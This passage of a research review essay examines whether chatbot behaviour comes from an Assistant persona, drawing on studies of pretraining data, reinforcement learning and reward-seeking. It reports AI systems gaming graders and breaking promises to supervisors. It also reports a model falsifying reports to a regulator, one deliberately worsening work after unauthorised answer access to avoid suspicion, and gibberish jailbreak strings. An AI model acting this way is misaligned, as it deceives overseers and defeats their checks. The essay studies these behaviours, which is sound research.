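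|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| More about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| More about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The changes on the matching questions go in the directions the persona account predicts, but their sizes do not fit a simple mixture. Suppose the ordinary text counts as 100 documents, 45 of them about misaligned AI. Adding 400 documents about good AI would lower the bad share to 45 in 500, or 9%, as observed. Tice and colleagues wrote nearly equal numbers of good and bad documents for each question, so adding the bad ones instead should raise the share to 445 in 500, or 89%. The measured figure was 51%. Bad documents might count for less because they repeat familiar stories, but the account gave no way to calculate this in advance.

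All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a system prompt describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with more good-AI text chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them was 36 points before post-training and 25 after, so roughly 70% of the benefit remained, but the comparison is rough because the system prompt itself lowered misalignment.

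The harm from bad-AI text did not last through post-training, after which the model trained on more of it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They also report that other ways of adding such text did cause a lasting increase in misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that both good and bad descriptions of AI carry over to the finished assistant, but the main comparison supports this only for the good ones.

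The model may also have learned a simpler rule, that the safer-sounding option is usually right when a text describes an AI making a choice. The held-back questions make it unlikely that the model just remembered particular situations, but they have the same two-option format. Testing the models on tasks with real opportunities to deceive or resist shutdown would show whether their character changed or they only learned a rule about such questions.

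The approach is at least practical. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and the average score on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

### Concern for animals

Because developers already train models to be honest and harmless, it can be hard to separate the effect of new documents from that of existing training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, avoided much of this problem by choosing a value that developers rarely target, empathy for other species. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on documents between pre-training and instruction training. Their documents imitated institutional reports and described this empathy as natural to a well-trained AI assistant, without ever telling the model to care about animals.

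After training on about 3,000 such documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% after training on compassionate answers to users' questions. The improvement extended to compassion for humans. This comparison does not show that descriptions work better than examples, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 0.19 million.

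The advantage over the question-and-answer version disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, although the paper's list of contributions describes the effect as surviving ordinary fine-tuning. If training only updated beliefs about the Assistant, unrelated examples should have changed its concern for animals very little. Tice and colleagues may have got a different result because they used about a thousand times as much synthetic text. The two studies also used different models and measured different values, so comparing them can't show how much text a lasting effect requires.

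### "I don't know" and "I can't say"

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep its system prompt secret. The developer could train it to answer questions about the prompt with "I don't know" or with "I can't say". Both answers keep the secret, but the first is untrue. Marks and colleagues also predict that training on the untrue answer will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, and researchers could test this with the same methods.

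Each answer in the training data multiplies the odds that the character is dishonest by a likelihood ratio, the probability that a dishonest character would give that answer divided by the probability that an honest one would. If a dishonest character would falsely claim ignorance 30% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time, each false claim of ignorance multiplies the odds by 30. If both would say "I can't say" equally often, that answer leaves the odds unchanged.

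In a fair test, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with each answer, until both kept the secret equally well. They would then measure how often each copy lies about unrelated subjects where it demonstrably knows the truth. A third copy, trained to say "I don't know" only when it lacks the information, would show whether the phrase spreads to other subjects even when it is learned honestly. The persona account predicts more lying only in the copy that learned to claim ignorance falsely. If that copy claimed ignorance more often but told no other kinds of lies, it would more likely have learned a phrase than a dishonest character. The test should also include questions that resemble the training requests, because the experiments with insecure code show that a change in behaviour can easily go unnoticed if it appears only in response to a cue.

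## Behaviour the persona picture does not explain

The proposed test of "I don't know" assumes that a chatbot's behaviour comes from the character it portrays. Marks and colleagues are unsure how far this is true, and they provide some of the best evidence that the character does not explain all of the behaviour.

### The coin-flip test

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, an unfinished message from a user. In it, the user describes two tasks, says a coin flip will decide between them, and starts to report the result. Heads meant a puzzle about rolling two dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Anthropic's earlier tests had placed the puzzle among the model's most preferred tasks and the program among its least preferred. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

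A pure predictor should not favour heads like this. The Assistant's character may affect how it responds to either task, but it has no influence on how somebody else's coin lands. In the mixture formula, every hidden author who tosses a fair coin and reports it honestly gives heads a probability of one half, and so does any weighted average of such authors. The prediction becomes lopsided only if the mixture includes authors whose coins always suit the Assistant, such as storytellers who need the plot to go a certain way. If these authors have weight w, heads gets (1 + w)/2 of the total probability given to heads and tails. The measured share is 88/89, so w would have to be about 98%.

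Marks and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on 50 variants of the coin-flip prompt, combining five preferred tasks with five dispreferred ones and swapping which task went with heads. The base model typically stayed close to 50%, while the finished model gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability. The pretraining text therefore doesn't seem to justify the extra weight. Post-training had changed how the model continued the user's lines, although it mainly teaches a model to write the Assistant's.

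This rules out the strictest version of fine-tuning as conditioning, in which the finished model is still a predictor and has only revised its beliefs about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues list several looser accounts that would fit. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. The model may have learned to expect events to go the Assistant's way, or it may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. Safety training may have lowered the probability of any word that the text ties to a harmful request. Letting the coin decide which task a stranger has to do could test this last explanation. The coin would still be biased if safety training had made harmful text less likely, but not if the model had a preference about the Assistant's own work.

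Post-training has inconsistent effects outside conversations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a list of instructions for making a biological weapon to continue, it always changed the subject, even though the text contained no user or Assistant. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it did much as a base model would and wrote the closing lines of a data file in which such a request might appear.

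### Faults in the rendering

Strings of apparently meaningless text can also make a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues found such strings in 2023 by automated search on open models. It is hard to see why a persona would become more willing to do harm after reading gibberish, and Marks and colleagues agree that this looks like a problem for the persona view.

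One defence of the persona view is that the strings exploit faults in the language model, which then portrays the Assistant badly, much as a drunk author might write a character badly. The search looked for strings that make the model begin its response by agreeing to help. After that opening, the persona view itself implies that the model will keep complying, because a character who has just agreed to help will probably help.

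Marks and colleagues treat odd mistakes in a similar way. When a chatbot says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they attribute the error to the limits of the language model, not to the absence of a persona. Similarly, if a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Neither explanation conflicts with the persona view. The line would count against the view only if it served some other purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers.

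This defence can easily make the theory untestable, because if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is a fault, no behaviour counts against it. The reply about meaningless strings can be tested, though. If a string works only by changing the first words of the answer, forcing those words without the string should produce as much compliance, and preventing them should remove the string's effect. For mistakes in general, the theory needs a way to recognise faults in advance. Faults should become rarer as the model gets better at the task, and they should not depend on whether the mistake would serve some aim.

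One example from Marks and colleagues fits the simple mixture poorly. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says no to simple arithmetic questions. A mixture of two consistent characters would produce some replies that are right throughout and others that are wrong throughout, but rarely one that switches twice.

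Sometimes the persona disappears. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that a chatbot asked to repeat one word many times could start producing text resembling its pre-training data. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a placeholder that programmers use for a missing prompt, it continued with what looked like the rest of a computer program. These cases are consistent with the idea that the model is a text predictor, but knowing the Assistant's personality would not have helped to forecast them.

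### What else might be acting

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour comes from. One, which they call the operating system view, is that all of it comes from the personas, and the language model is like a simulation engine with no goals of its own.

The best argument for this view is that adapting an existing persona should take less learning than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Pre-training teaches a model to portray people with many different goals in many situations. Post-training then consists almost entirely of conversations in which the rewarded answers are ones a helpful, knowledgeable person could give. One comparison that Marks and colleagues cite offers some support for this view, since fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were specific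 to post-training. They warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would tend to overlook the new ones.

The router view adds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona the model uses. For example, if a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model could learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention. The model would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas cared about it, and we could not find that aim by studying any one persona.

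A router could deceive people without portraying a liar. Suppose a model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is honest, so learning to switch need not make the model more likely to lie about other subjects. This is one possible explanation if the "I don't know" experiment found that dishonesty did not spread.

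On the masked shoggoth view, named after a Lovecraft monster, the language model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant for as long as that serves them. The best support for this view comes from networks that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone. They had no human examples to learn from, so their goal-directed behaviour can't have come from a persona. Enough reinforcement learning might produce such behaviour in a language model too. The main evidence against the view, at least for current models, is that the ordinary text they write outside conversations shows little sign of a consistent hidden aim.

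The model could also be writing a story in which a sincerely helpful Assistant is later corrupted. The Assistant's character before the corruption would then give no warning of it, because the change would come from the story's plot rather than from anything the Assistant intends.

In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that the part of an AI system that talks to users, promises to obey and apologises for failures does not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who passed on reassurances he probably believed and learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. In Yudkowsky's account, the friendly persona is sincere but poorly informed, and need not be a disguise for a hidden agent. The argument rests largely on personal observation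 of two models from the summer of 2026, but it fits the earlier finding by Weckauff and colleagues that fine-tuning can change a model's harmful behaviour without changing how it describes itself.

### Siding with the grader

These views differ most in their predictions about reinforcement learning. A persona account predicts that training will strengthen characters who would give the rewarded answers. But a model could also learn to work out what the grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart because they produce the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

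Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. For each belief, they fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The documents described somebody's preferences but not how AI systems behaved, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

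In early trials, the researchers found that a single belief wasn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may be inferring that users like that style too. They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy, the grader preferred style f and the other party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences were reversed. With R as the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

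gap = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(other party prefers f)

where logit R is the log-odds corresponding to R. A positive gap means that the grader's supposed preference had more influence. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps correctly favoured whichever party each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that aimed to improve abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

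A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

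The documents may have made honesty more prominent overall, since both versions lowered the rate well below its previous level at the early stage. That would affect the individual percentages more than the contrast between them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that the effect also appeared in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

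The persona view did not predict that the Assistant would become a character who studies for the exam rather than a conscientious programmer. A supporter could still say that training had selected such a character, since pre-training text contains plenty of people like this. The experiment also relies on a model acting on descriptions it has read, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence for personas. But the late model behaved in ways that few exam-takers would. When asked for a random odd number, it answered 4 after reading stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

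The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher vigji repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover, as we would expect from a persona account.

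### Selection by reward

To explain these differences, researchers need a model of which traits spread during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows one from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be a score for how strongly a reply shows some trait, and let ω be the reply's probability after a round of training divided by its probability before. For traits that can be scored from the prompt and reply alone, the equation reduces to

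change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose 10% of replies flatter the user, and training makes those replies 1.5 times as probable on average. The covariance is 0.05, and the share of flattering replies rises to 15%. A trait can spread in this way even if nobody rewarded it, as long as it tends to appear in replies that earn a reward for something else.

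The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any training method and can't be wrong about a language model. Since ω includes the probabilities after training, the equation describes a change that has already happened. To make a forecast, we need a rule for ω. Under conditioning, a character gains weight if it would have been likely to produce the training data. In reinforcement learning, a kind of reply gains weight if it earned more reward than the alternatives.

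The two rules can agree when reinforcement learning is weak. Under the penalty that Su and colleagues analysed, the best solution multiplies each reply's earlier probability by e^(reward/penalty weight). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the log-likelihood. If one reply's reward is 1 unit higher than another's and the penalty weight is 1, its odds relative to the other reply rise by a factor of 2.7, and a familiar character may still be the best description of the result. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the factor is about 10⁴³, so training can favour replies that were almost impossible under any character in the original text.

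*How does reinforcement learning affect models* makes a similar distinction. It accepts that weak reinforcement learning may look like persona selection, but argues that strong reinforcement learning does something else. Its evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful, whereas choosing among human-like characters should leave the reasoning human-like. Marks and colleagues don't think the persona view clearly predicts either outcome, because a model may treat its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or merely as a calculation that helps it write the Assistant's answer.

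In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues aim to measure such training pressures with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they tested on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Arguments about why traits spread are still mostly qualitative, and the team hopes such measurements will give researchers a shared basis for testing them.

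An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests why more varied training might favour reward-seeking. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, the expected reward is

p·S + (1 − p)·L

Suppose a model reasons about reward (reward-seeking) with probability p = 0.1%. Its average reward is S = 0.6 when it does so and L = 0.4 when it relies on skills specific to the environment. A small increase in the log-odds of reward-seeking raises the expected reward by p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.0002, times the increase. If L is treated as the probability of succeeding through local skill, the same increase in its log-odds raises the expected reward by (1 − p)·L(1 − L), or about 0.24, times the increase. In a single environment, local skill therefore starts to improve about 1,200 times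 as fast as reward-seeking, which may never become common.

The same amount of training could instead be spread over 1,200 environments. If reward-seeking carries over completely between them and local skills don't carry over at all, every update strengthens reward-seeking, but only one in 1,200 strengthens each local skill. By this rough calculation, the two start to grow at about the same rate. In the full simulations, reward-seeking won once the environments were varied enough, and more variety was needed when its starting probability was lower.

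The result depends on reward-seeking getting more reward than local skill at the start and transferring at least as well. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the sharp division between two kinds of attempt, and says that further analysis is hardly worthwhile until experiments support them. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so varied training need not favour reward-seeking in particular. These toy models are therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting what the next language model will do.

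They also don't require the thing that spreads to be a character. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models by the computations that influence their actions in particular contexts, partly because this may better match what training changes. A persona could be a large bundle of these computations, and reinforcement learning might strengthen a few of them without changing the rest.

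### Deliberately poor work

Both the persona view and selection by reward can explain why a model would deliberately do worse work than it could. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's published report on the model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a solution it had deliberately made worse because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

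Lack of ability can't explain why a model would hide the signs of its cheating, so the persona view can't dismiss this behaviour as that kind of fault. A persona could explain it, since a human cheat might do the same to avoid getting caught. Selection by reward could explain it too, if hiding the signs had earned more reward during training.

The cause would be harder to identify if the model gave no reason. Suppose a model secretly did worse work on tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented differently, and also showed ethical doubts about the research. A person with such doubts might work badly on purpose, but an honest person would refuse openly, and developers train the Assistant to be honest. Explaining the gap in quality by persona would therefore require assuming that the character is also willing to deceive an employer, which can't be inferred from the doubts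 alone. If the gap grew during reinforcement learning, training might have strengthened a reluctant character, or it might have rewarded some habit that happened to harm work on safety tasks more.

An experiment could help separate these explanations by changing the reasons for doubt while keeping the task the same. If the model did better work after learning that a project had proper safeguards, its objections were probably affecting its work. If its performance depended only on words such as "safety", a learned association would be the more likely explanation. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether the doubts came before or after the drop in performance.

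### Research that assumed a pure predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, was the most ambitious attempt to base a safety strategy on the predictor picture. They considered how people could safely use a very capable language model if it really were a predictor of text in the world. Instead of giving the model goals, a user would describe a situation in which the desired text was likely to appear, such as a future journal with a new paper on AI safety, and let the model predict the paper.

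The main danger Hubinger and colleagues identified follows from Bayes' rule. The model has to infer who would have written such a text, and the most likely author of an extraordinary paper may be another AI, possibly a malicious one. If AI systems write 1% of the papers in the situation described, and a paper of the requested quality is 200 times as likely to come from an AI as from a human, the probability of an AI author rises from 1% to 67%. A request for an ordinary paper would leave it near 1%. They therefore suggested describing situations in which a human author was more likely, and expected the approach to work best for abilities around or slightly above the human level.

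The strategy assumed that the most useful models would remain predictors, or at least behave like predictors given extra information. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether this would hold after training on human feedback. Developers then put far more effort into reinforcement learning. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, reinforcement learning now uses at least as much computing as pre-training, and the character set up by earlier training can drift substantially. Describing a situation carefully offers little protection if the model is responding to its estimate of what a grader wants.

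The research's plan for using the most capable chatbots therefore depended on a kind of training that developers did not keep using. The research still applies to base models, and its warning about predicting other AI systems has held up better. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a line of reasoning about a secret goal, the model continued it by naming the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They consider it very unlikely that post-training had encouraged this goal. The model seems to have predicted what an AI in that sort of text would say.

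Pre-training also determines where reinforcement learning starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how initial differences can grow during training, as tendencies that are already common gain a further advantage. In *Physics of RL*, lowering the initial probability of reward-seeking means that training has to be more varied before reward-seeking dominates. Changing what a pre-trained model predicts about AI systems could therefore still affect the finished model. The size of the effect depends on quantities that researchers would have to measure in real training runs, such as how well each tendency carries over between environments.
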